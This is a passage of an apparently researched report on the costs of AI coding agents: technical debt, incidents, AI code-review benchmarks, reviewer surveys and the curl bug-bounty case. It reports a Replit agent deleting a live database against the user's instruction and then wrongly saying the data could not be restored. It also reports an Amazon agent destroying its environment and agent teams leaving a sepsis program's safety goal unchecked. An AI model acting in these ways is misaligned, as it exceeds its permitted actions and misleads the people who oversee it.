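|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Code complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| How long the speed gain lasted | Two months | At least six months | About three months |

An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Complexity is a score for how hard the code's branches and loops are to follow. It stayed high in all three groups for the six months studied, including where the extra speed had disappeared.

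Technical debt probably explains only part of the lost speed. He et al. estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel Cursor's effect on the number of lines added. Their model implies that a 42% rise in complexity reduces the next month's added lines by about 22% (1.42^(−0.718) ≈ 0.78). That reduction is substantial but far too small to cancel the initial surge, when projects added three to five times as many lines. Developers may also have stopped using Cursor, since the speed gain persisted in months when they were still editing its settings.

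Much of the added complexity comes from having more code. When He and colleagues controlled for project size, Cursor's effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. The results for projects that already used an AI editor are the least certain, because their complexity had begun to rise before they adopted agents.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the agent data to see whether written instructions help. Some projects keep files of coding standards and rules for agents in the shared code. Among projects where an agent was the first AI tool, complexity rose by 27% in those with such files and 53% in those without, while warnings rose by 14% and 24%, respectively. Both groups gained speed.

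The evidence for this finding is weak, though it would be useful if true because the files take little effort to write. Fewer than 4% of the projects with files had them before adopting an agent, and teams that write them may be more careful in other ways. The gap could also be due to chance. If the two complexity estimates are independent, they differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two.

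### How long the problems stay

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems introduced by 302,600 commits with a visible AI mark in 6,299 projects. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit, then checked whether each new problem was still present in the latest version.

About 9% of the AI commits introduced at least one problem. Of the 484,366 problems introduced, 89% were code smells, such as unused variables or error handlers that hide every error. The commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 versus 432,748). But they added more correctness problems than they fixed, and they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

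In the latest version of each project, 22.7% of the problems remained. The share was 22.8% for problems more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. If developers cleared problems at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones would remain. More likely, most disappear early and the rest linger, although the older commits also came from earlier tools. Some problems can disappear because someone deleted the whole file, so not every missing problem was deliberately fixed.

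The study doesn't compare agents' code with handwritten code, where such problems also persist, so it can't show that agents leave more technical debt than people do. It also doesn't measure how much work the remaining problems cause. In a manual check, about 86% of the flagged problems were real, but some, such as an unused variable, may never take up anyone's time.

Companies that sell AI review tools report worse figures, though they profit if customers worry about defects. According to The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026), CodeRabbit found 1.7 times as many problems in AI-written pull requests as in human ones, and Entelligence claims that companies use 44% of their tokens to fix bugs that their own AI created.

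### When upkeep would overtake the gain

The programmer James Shore, whom The Next Web quotes, argues that writing code twice as fast is a trap unless maintenance costs halve. A simple model can test this. Suppose a team has 100 hours a month, and measure features by the hours they would take to write by hand. Each unit then needs c hours of upkeep every month. If the team writes s times as fast as by hand, its total features after t months are

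F = (100/c)(1 − e^(−sct)).

With c = 0.01, the total approaches 10,000, the point at which upkeep would take all the team's time. A team that writes twice as fast approaches that limit sooner, so after about six years it adds fewer new features each month than the slower team, but its total is never lower. Shore's condition is therefore too strict if the extra features are worth having.

The result changes if AI-written features need more upkeep than handwritten ones. If AI makes a team 13.7% faster, a gain the same size as Chen and Stratton's best estimate for resolved issues, and upkeep per feature is 9% higher, the team stays ahead for about twelve years. If upkeep is 42% higher, it falls behind after a little less than four. The 9% and 42% figures are the Cursor study's two estimates for complexity, and nobody has shown that upkeep rises in proportion to complexity. Borg and colleagues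 ran the only experiment that timed developers who later worked on the code, and found no sign that AI use slowed them down. A modest gain could still turn into a loss over several years, which is longer than any study has followed agent-written code.

### Throughput and instability in DORA's surveys

The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on almost 5,000 survey responses. DORA measures throughput by how quickly and how often teams release software, and instability by how often releases fail and by the rework rate, which is the share of releases that are unplanned. The analyst firm RedMonk notes that unplanned releases should be more common than outright failures.

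Teams that used more AI reported lower throughput in 2024 and higher throughput in 2025, but greater instability in both years. DORA's 2025 report suggests that teams have adapted for speed but their underlying systems have not yet done so. As Bhati notes, a survey of this kind can't establish that AI caused these changes, though the report's wording implies that it did. Fast-moving teams may adopt more AI and also accept more failures.

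DORA followed this in May 2026 with a report on the financial return from AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report describes a dip in productivity in the first one to three months before output climbs. Cursor projects showed the opposite pattern, with an early surge that faded. A blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), adds that the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% in the report's model.

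The post also reports that incidents per pull request rose 242% and monthly incidents rose almost 60%. These figures can't both be true of the same teams unless the teams more than halved their pull requests (1.6 / 3.42 = 0.47), yet the post describes teams doing more work. The 60% increase is easier to believe, because a firm that releases 36% more changes while its failure rate rises from 5% to 6% would have 63% more failures.

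### Incidents and their causes

The clearest cases of AI-written faults are small errors in a single line, because the project's history records who wrote that line. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, the agent Devin added a call that used an undefined variable. The call failed every time it ran, and the maintainer fixed it after 42 days. Copilot made a similar mistake in Intel's camera software, which a maintainer fixed after three weeks. Liu and colleagues document both cases but not how they affected users.

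In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it, although he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company promised a refund and began to separate test databases from live ones automatically. The agent had also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Being able to restore it probably kept the loss small.

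The cause is less clear in a case at Amazon. The Financial Times, citing employees, reported in February 2026 that the company's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption in December by deleting and recreating the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying an engineer's access permissions were too broad and that any tool could have done the same. It said the interruption had affected one cost-reporting service in one region of mainland China. It then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

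The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can carry out a destructive action that only a person's mistake made possible. Either way, the new review rule takes engineers' time on every later change it covers, including harmless ones. The engineer who spoke to Chen and Stratton described a similar response to outages, a new rule requiring senior approval.

Some companies pay for safeguards before anything goes wrong. After Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled, the company reviewed its reliability controls and changed its testing, monitoring and ability to undo releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). This spending is part of the cost of verification, but incident counts don't include it.

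### How often incidents would have to happen

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) points out that short-term productivity measures cannot capture costs that appear only later. Most studies are also too small to detect rare events. METR's 2025 trial included 136 tasks with AI allowed. If one such task in 200 later caused a serious incident, the researchers would have had a 51% chance of seeing none, even if they had followed the code for years. A trial would need about 4,700 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the risk from 0.5% to 1%.

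It is easier to work out how many incidents would cancel a measured gain. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers who each work 40 hours a week. If the extra issues are as valuable as the rest, Chen and Stratton's 13.7% gain is worth about 2,375 hours a month. In the table, the hours lost to an incident include customers' losses, converted into hours.

| Cost of one incident | Additional incidents that would cancel the gain |
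|---|---|
| 40 hours | 59 a month |
| 400 hours | 6 a month |
| 4,000 hours | One every seven weeks |

The threshold applies only to incidents beyond those that handwritten code would have caused. Engineers repairing an outage resolve fewer other issues, so the 13.7% already reflects part of the repair time, and the threshold may be somewhat higher than the table shows.

A firm would notice 59 extra incidents a month. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, and reverts did not rise as a share of changes at the companies that published revert rates. Frequent, moderately expensive incidents are therefore unlikely to erase the gain. These results also fit the findings on debt, since most of the problems that static analysis finds are too minor for anyone to report them or revert the change.

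Bug counts are much less informative about very expensive incidents, because one disaster every seven weeks adds a single report to hundreds of others. The failure rates in DORA's model have the same limitation. At those rates, if the firm's releases rose from 1,000 to 1,360 a month, its failures would rise from 50 to about 82. The 32 extra failures would cancel the gain only if they took up an average of about 75 hours each. Engineers can undo many failed releases within hours, but a single 4,000-hour incident would add 125 hours to that average. To judge whether its agents are worth using, a firm therefore needs to know what its few largest incidents cost and which of them would have happened without the agents.

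## Using AI to review AI-written code

Catching a fault before the merge usually costs less than repairing the damage afterward, but someone has to read the code. If an AI reviewer could do that, the cost might fall to a few dollars in tokens, and review would no longer limit the gains from coding agents. Many teams are trying this, and at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output, more pull requests now get an automated review than a human one. The savings depend on how many faults the AI reviewer catches, what it costs to run, and how long people spend on its comments.

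### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer usually starts when a developer opens a pull request. It reads the description and the changed lines, searches the rest of the project for code the change could affect, and posts comments, often with suggested fixes. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) logged what ten models did during such reviews. Reading and searching took up 75% of the models' steps, and running code only 8%.

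Running code can reveal faults that are hard to see by reading it. While reviewing a change to a video downloader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, tried the new code on them, and found that it worked on only two of the nine livestream pages tested. More often, the models missed the fault even after opening the faulty file. The six strongest opened that file in 95.6% of their runs but correctly identified the fault in only 56.2%.

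Some products use several agents to review each change. According to Help Net Security's *New Claude tool uses AI agents to find bugs in pull requests*, Anthropic's Code Review uses agents to look for bugs in parallel, then filters out false alarms and ranks the remaining findings by severity.

### When an AI review pays for itself

Suppose a team makes 100 changes, and 10 of them contain a fault that would otherwise reach users and take five hours to repair. An AI reviewer that catches six of these faults saves 30 hours. If it leaves six comments on every change and a developer spends two minutes on each, the comments take 20 hours. At $3 a review, the fees come to $300, or three hours of a developer's time at $100 an hour, which leaves the team seven hours ahead.

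At $20 a review, the fees are worth 20 hours of work, and the team loses a net 10 hours. Halving the number of comments while keeping all six good ones would let the team break even. In the cheaper case, the time people spend is worth far more than the fees, so a reviewer that costs almost nothing to run can still be a net loss if it comments too much.

### How many faults AI reviewers catch

The best measurement comes from Yang and colleagues, who traced 1,000 confirmed bugs in 98 open-source projects back to the pull requests that introduced them. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were reported afterward. Each AI reviewer examined the original change with no indication that it contained a bug, and a panel of three models judged whether any of the reviewer's top five findings matched the confirmed bug.

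| Model | Bugs that people caught | Bugs that people missed | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | $0.13 |

Overall, Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier. Newer models have come out since, so the best AI reviewers today probably catch more, though the improvement may be smaller. *GPT-6 Astra in code review* (Thorelli and Al-Hossami, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught about 4% more labeled bugs in tests at CodeRabbit, which sells AI reviews.

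Results on public code may overstate how well the models find bugs, because the models could have seen these projects in training. Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 800 changes from two private code repositories at a large company, and detection fell by up to 25.5% (apparently percentage points, as elsewhere in the paper). Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. That difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The rest may be because the models lack knowledge about the company's software.

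A second benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), gives a much lower figure. It tested nine AI reviewers on 174 known defects, and the best found about a third. Two differences between the benchmarks help explain the gap. Every defect in CR-Bench-v2 had escaped the original review, and the models were older. GPT-5 mini, which was included in both tests, found about a third of the escaped bugs in each.

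### False alarms

Neither benchmark directly measures the false-alarm rate. Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, but those that don't match the known bug may be other real bugs. Pereira and colleagues come closest with a usefulness rate, the share of comments that either identify the known defect or make another valid suggestion. The rate was 78% for Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, so about 22% of its comments did neither.

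Gemini Code Assist also found only 8.1% of the known defects. Its users see mostly sensible comments and can't see the defects it missed, so they could easily overrate it.

Developers also disagree somewhat about which review comments are useful. When three experienced developers labeled the same 60 comments, pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model asked to find problems may also flag too many. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports systematic overcorrection when models judge whether code meets its requirements.

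### What developers do with the comments

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI code review in real use. It covers 54,713 comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex left on pull requests in 341 Python projects. Developers marked 71% of the comments as resolved, with rates of 73% for Copilot, 67% for Cursor and 55% for Codex.

These rates don't rank the tools by skill, because the resolved comments covered different kinds of problems. Among them, 88% of those from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, but only 18% of Copilot's did. Another 20% of Copilot's were about documentation, which is usually easy to fix. People also acted on 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made code change and 64.6% of those that didn't.

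Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments got a reply. Cynthia and colleagues read a sample of 470 of these discussions to find out why developers had left the comments open.

| What the developer's reply showed | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment but didn't mark it as resolved | 114 |
| The code was that way on purpose | 112 |
| The comment was wrong | 67 |
| Disagreed or questioned the claim | 39 |
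| Needed more discussion | 36 |
| Passed the task to an agent or a colleague | 31 |
| Put it off until later | 25 |
| Other reasons | 46 |

In one case, the agent objected that an alert was slow to disappear, and the developer replied that this was the desired behavior. Even a reviewer highly skilled at reading code can't tell whether behavior like this is intended unless the team has written down what it wants.

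A comment marked "resolved" was not necessarily useful, because developers can mark it that way just to clear the screen, so the label is only a rough sign of usefulness. Of the unresolved comments, 93% got no response, which is even harder to interpret. Cynthia and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 60% to 70% of AI comments stayed unresolved, roughly the reverse of their own result. Their paper gives December 2023 as the cutoff for pull requests, before some of these agents existed. The date is presumably a mistake, and it leaves the age of the tools unclear.

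Yang and colleagues did not time developers themselves, but they cite two studies that measured time. In a controlled experiment, AI reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems, but did not help them find more serious problems or save them time. In a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, developers acted on many AI comments, but pull requests took longer to close. Both studies used older models, although a survey at Microsoft also found that AI review was not associated with easier review queues.

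### When two checks miss the same faults

A second check helps only if it catches faults the first one missed. Suppose a program has 100 faults and the first check misses 20. If the second check also misses 20% of faults, independently of the first, it will catch about 16 of those 20 and leave about four. If both checks miss the same faults, all 20 remain and the money spent on the second check is wasted.

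The bug data from Yang and colleagues can be used to estimate this overlap for people and AI. Out of every 100 bugs in the benchmark, people missed 50, Opus 5 missed about 28, and both missed 18. If the misses were independent, both would have missed 14, and if they overlapped completely, 28. The AI reviewer therefore misses the same bugs as people somewhat more often than chance would predict, but adding it still raises the share of bugs caught from 50% to 82%.

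Adding more AI reviewers catches far fewer additional bugs than it would if their misses were independent. On its own, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol missed 42.7% of the bugs. Three independent reviews with that miss rate would together miss less than 8%. When an agent merged three reviews by the same model, the result still missed 39.2%, at about 3.6 times the cost. A mix of models from Anthropic and OpenAI missed 40.2%, so using different vendors did not help. Shared blind spots may not explain the whole shortfall, because the merging agent may have thrown out some correct findings.

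These figures compare reviewers with each other but don't show how often a reviewer misses the same problems as the agent that wrote the code. That matters most when the same model writes and reviews the code. Many of the code changes in the benchmark were also made before coding agents existed.

An example from Yang and colleagues suggests how such an overlap could arise. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, all the models approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what it was supposed to do. An agent that writes a change usually writes the comments and description too, and if these are wrong, they can mislead both AI and human reviewers.

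### Whether models favor their own code

A model might also review its own code too leniently. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) explains that this bias is hard to test for, because a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right.

One way around this is to compare the model's verdicts with test results. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses a bias coefficient,

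(ΣJ − ΣO) / n,

where J is 1 if the model judges a program correct and 0 if not, O is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if not, and n is the number of programs. A positive value means the model is too lenient. A model that approves five broken programs and rejects five working ones scores zero, so a reviewer can be free of bias and still be useless.

*Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between two solutions without knowing who wrote them. The only clear case of favoritism was Claude Haiku, which chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of the difference came from a preference for documented code. When only one of the two solutions had a written description, Claude picked that one 84% of the time. After the researchers evened out such surface features, no model showed a significant preference for its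 own work. DeepSeek had preferred the other model's code even before that adjustment.

The tests so far suggest that shared blind spots are a bigger worry than favoritism. They don't settle the matter, because choosing between two solutions differs from deciding whether to approve one.

### Agents that check less in a team

Developers also have agents review each other's work while the agents build a program together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coders.

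In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because catching that many cases in the test data costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the experiment measured which goal the agents gave up.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of patient cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a model's results on one task are a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on another.

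In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average, and these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of that difference. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent kept to its own part and none took charge of the whole. The pattern was weaker in the news task, where the same behaviors explained part of the gap for only one model.

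Review by other agents did not reliably help. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing each other, and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file.

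The experiment used only Claude models and tested how they chose between conflicting goals, not how well they found ordinary bugs. Still, it suggests that AI reviewers may log many approvals even when no agent on the team has run the finished program.

### Products and prices

Vendors now sell AI systems that handle a code change through to the merge. Anthropic's Claude Ship went into beta on November 23, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) says that Code Review comments on the change, PR Steward repairs failed tests and responds to comments, and Claude Approvals uses rules written by the team to decide whether the change can be merged. Code Review did not approve changes when it launched in March, according to VentureBeat.

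Teams can still require a person to review sensitive code. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* page recommends starting in an "observe mode", where the system posts its decisions but approves nothing, until those decisions match the human reviewers'. This test is sensible and inexpensive, but it measures agreement with people, who also miss faults.

Anthropic's March announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, put the average price of a review at $15 to $25, depending on the size and complexity of the change. Claude Code itself costs an average of about $13 per developer per active day, according to Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*. At the company with the doubling order, the average developer opened about 44 pull requests in April. Reviewing each one once at $20 would cost about $890 per developer, slightly more than the $856 per developer that the company spent on Claude Code that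 month. At the $2.97 that Yang and colleagues paid for an Opus 5 review, the same reviews would cost about $130.

At either price, the review costs less than 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. But the cost is still significant, and at the higher price it could double a team's AI bill.

Anthropic reports that its Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests from June to September, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. If merged pull requests had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes would have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). There was no comparison group, the agents writing the code may have improved over the same months, and AI review was only one of the team's checks. Anthropic, which profits from both writing and reviewing code with AI, warns on the same page that Claude Ship may miss bugs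 and security problems.

According to VentureBeat, the company also says the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. That increase doesn't show how many faults the comments caught.

The Claude Code team says it aims to find the smallest amount of human review that doesn't increase reverts or incidents (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). This is a reasonable way to save people's time, but rare, expensive failures take a long time to show up in either measure.

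### What still falls to people

AI reviewers can take over much of the first search for bugs, at least in open-source code. Some companies also let them replace the human reviewer for routine changes, as Meta does with changes its risk model rates as safe. Yang and colleagues think the evidence supports replacing human reviewers only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. Pereira and colleagues also advise against letting AI reviewers decide what gets merged.

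People are still better at some parts of code review. In the benchmark, people's odds of catching a problem, relative to AI reviewers' odds, were 2.7 times as high for maintainability problems, such as code that will be hard to change later, as for functional bugs. AI reviewers also did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed code, tests and settings. This is a problem for teams that use coding agents, because agents tend to produce larger changes.

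Even when the AI reviewer finds a fault, someone has to decide whether the behavior was intended and whether the fix is right. Part of the checking therefore moves from the colleague who used to read the change to the developer who opened it, who is often one of the project's most experienced people. The most active fifth of developers in each project handled 78% of the Copilot comments that the author of the change resolved.

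## Which people do the checking: surveys of reviewers and reports from open-source maintainers

A person who uses an agent can check its work herself or leave that to someone else. In the discount-code example, the developer saved time by forwarding the agent's attempt unread, which made more work for her colleague. Company logs rarely show how often this happens, because they don't record what an author did before asking for a review. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of reviewers and from open-source maintainers who have written about their workload.

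Surveys can show who feels burdened and how people say they check code. They are a poor way to measure how long work takes, as the developers' mistaken estimates in METR's 2025 trial showed. They also can't establish causes, since a reviewer may blame agents for a worse week caused by a smaller team or a tighter deadline.

### Authors who cannot explain their own changes

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) studies a large software company that it doesn't name, though all four researchers worked at Microsoft. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen because they were among the most active reviewers. They then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code, and 2,590 answered, about 9% of those invited. The median respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews.

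Several interviewees said that authors no longer read the code they submit. One had asked an author about a choice in the code and got the reply "AI just did this and I left it like that." Another spent several rounds of review trying to coach an agent by sending comments through its user, but the agent still got the change wrong. That reviewer saw reviewers taking on more responsibility, with "zero responsibility on the authors".

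Survey respondents said whether such problems had become more or less common since people began writing code with AI. The remaining respondents saw no change.

| Problem | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
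| A poorly explained change took extra time to understand | 42% | 25% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The author's revisions did not address the comments | 24% | 31% |
| The author did not respect the reviewer's time | 22% | 31% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

These answers support the complaint about authors who can't explain their code, but they don't show that authors have generally become ruder or more careless. Written descriptions have improved, probably because agents produce one for every change. But a description can cover what a change does without covering why anyone wanted it, and an author who hasn't read the code can't supply the reason.

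The interviewees were gloomier than the survey respondents. They described authors who ignored comments and repeated the same mistakes, while the survey found both problems less common than before. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with heavy review loads encounter careless authors more often, though two dozen interviews can't establish this. If they are right, company-wide averages understate the burden on the people who do most of the reviewing.

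Code from careful authors also takes more work to review than it used to, because reviewers can't tell careful authors from careless ones. Reviewers used to check code less closely when the author had a good record, but that record is a poor guide when they don't know how much of the change the author has read. One interviewee said every pull request now needs the same scrutiny, "as if an intern has written the code".

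Of the respondents, 56% said that reviewing drained them more than before, and 24% disagreed. Reviewing also seems to be losing some of its value as teaching. Their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring, according to 62% of respondents, while 19% disagreed. A senior engineer who explains a design to a junior one may save time on later reviews, but this is less likely if the junior engineer pastes the explanation into an agent's prompt.

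### Evidence that reviewers have to rebuild

When an author can't vouch for a change, the reviewer has to find other grounds for approving it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. The respondents appear to be the same people surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost*, so the two papers don't count as independent evidence.

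For human-written changes, 28.5% of respondents said that working through the critical cases in their heads was enough evidence to approve, compared with 55.2% for AI-written changes. The share who would block approval while doubts remained was also higher for AI-written changes, at 43.9% compared with 19.4%. Respondents put less weight on test coverage when the code was AI-written, gave higher priority to running it themselves, and were more likely to rewrite part of it to check the logic.

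The author could have done all of this work first, with a better idea of what the change was for. If the author spends 20 minutes testing the critical cases and reports the results, the reviewer may need five minutes to check that the right cases are there. Otherwise, the reviewer has to work out what the critical cases are and then do the 20 minutes of testing.

Reviewers may not behave as they say they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labeled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they were more likely to accept a faulty revision when the code was more complex. The eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues found that reviewers looked longer at code labeled as AI-generated, so suspicion of AI code may lengthen reviews without changing decisions.

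People who say they review everything often do less than a full check. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Of the respondents, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% thought reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the effects of a change might spread.

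The same survey asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. So they most often hold the agent's user responsible, even where much of the checking has moved to someone else. The survey's most quoted result is that 45% call review capacity the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. That result calls for some caution because the sponsor benefits if companies believe that human review can't keep up.

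Some checks can't move to a reviewer, because an agent may ask for permission to run commands or read files while it works, and the effects may never appear in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. If such an action deletes data or exposes a password, a colleague who reads the pull request will probably see no sign of it.

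Most of these developers said that agents had lightened their workload, though many found supervising them mentally demanding. The sample isn't representative, and responses to paid online surveys now have to be checked too. Wu and colleagues offered up to $6 per submission, received 583 and kept 203. One rejected submission contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", and in five others the respondent claimed to be a bot or language model.

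In some projects, nobody takes over the checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined merged pull requests in the open-source AI projects of 224 organizations. About 80% of the pull requests without a trace of AI had been reviewed. The rate for those with a trace of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people seem to account for the gap. Among those the paper calls fleet operators, presumably because they run many agents at once, the review rate was below 30%.

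### Faster reviews and longer queues

Of the 2,590 respondents to the Microsoft researchers' survey, 82% had used AI for their own reviews, mostly to understand a change or to draft comments. Most said it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and only 22% found it easier.

People who used AI for reviews reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. Newman and colleagues think this is probably because overloaded reviewers turn to AI. One interviewee said he built a review agent because reviews might otherwise have taken up eight hours a day.

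Reviews can get faster while the total time spent on them rises. If AI cuts the time per review by a quarter and the number of reviews grows by half, total review time goes up by about 13% (0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125). The survey therefore doesn't show that AI review is useless, since these reviewers might have fallen further behind without it.

AI review also produces comments that people have to check. Among people who had seen such comments on changes they were reviewing, 89% said they had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. One interviewee avoided running an AI reviewer on colleagues' changes because he would then be responsible for verifying all of its comments. If a bot posted them automatically, someone else was responsible for verifying them.

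An AI reviewer may attract more submissions. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) compared 689 open-source maintainers who began receiving Copilot's reviews with others who had not yet started. Those who received the reviews went on to review about 10% more pull requests and wrote or received about 14% more review comments on each. Submissions from people jumped in the first month, then fell below the comparison group's level. Submissions from bots kept growing, but most of the bots were simple programs that follow fixed rules, for example to update a software component, rather than AI agents.

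The timing fits the idea that people submit more when they expect quick feedback. But maintainers may have started using Copilot just as their projects were getting busier, and a maintainer who handles more pull requests is more likely to come across a Copilot review. To reduce this problem, Xu and colleagues left out each maintainer's first Copilot-reviewed change, but that probably doesn't eliminate it.

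### Experienced contributors in open source

Open-source projects accept changes from strangers, so the author and the reviewer often don't share an employer. A company that gains from faster coding can give its reviewers more time or money, but an open-source maintainer usually gets neither from the stranger whose change they review.

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* is the study people cite most for this shift. When GitHub Copilot had its limited release in June 2021, it officially supported only five programming languages. The study compared contributors to Microsoft's open-source projects who worked in those languages with contributors who worked in others. After the release, core contributors, the quarter who had made the most commits beforehand, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits of their own. The least active quarter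 made 43.5% more commits.

Extra reviewing can't explain most of the drop in the experts' own work, even if every review also became slower. Before Copilot, the average core contributor at Microsoft made 976 commits and reviewed 166 pull requests a year. A 6.5% increase in reviews is about 11 more a year, while a 19% drop in commits is about 185 fewer. For the extra reviews to explain the whole drop, each would have had to displace about 17 commits.

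One possible explanation is the way the study defined its groups. People selected for an unusually busy or quiet year tend to move back toward their usual level the next year, with or without Copilot. The paper's equations don't remove this effect, because they compare core contributors with the whole control group rather than with its core contributors. The effect can't easily explain why core contributors did more reviews, since their reviewing should have declined too. But that increase is small, and in the paper's main table it barely meets a lenient threshold for statistical significance.

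The data also end in July 2022, when Copilot could complete lines of code but not submit a pull request. The study is reasonable evidence that easier coding brought in more work from less experienced people, but we can infer little from it about how much reviewing today's agents cause.

### What happened at curl

The best-documented case of a single project is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, says it has perhaps thirty billion installations. A flaw in curl can therefore affect a great many people, and for years the project paid outsiders who found one.

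Finding a security flaw used to take skill and patience, but language models made it possible to write a convincing report without finding one. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides, debunks one such report, which described a faulty function that did not exist and a crash that did not happen. The curl team had to investigate each report to learn that it was false. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that curl's rewards for reporting security flaws, which began in 2019, would stop on January 31, 2026.

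The project also moved its security reports from the reporting platform HackerOne to GitHub, which turned out to be a mistake. *curl security moves again* (2026) explains that the project returned to HackerOne a month later, still without rewards.

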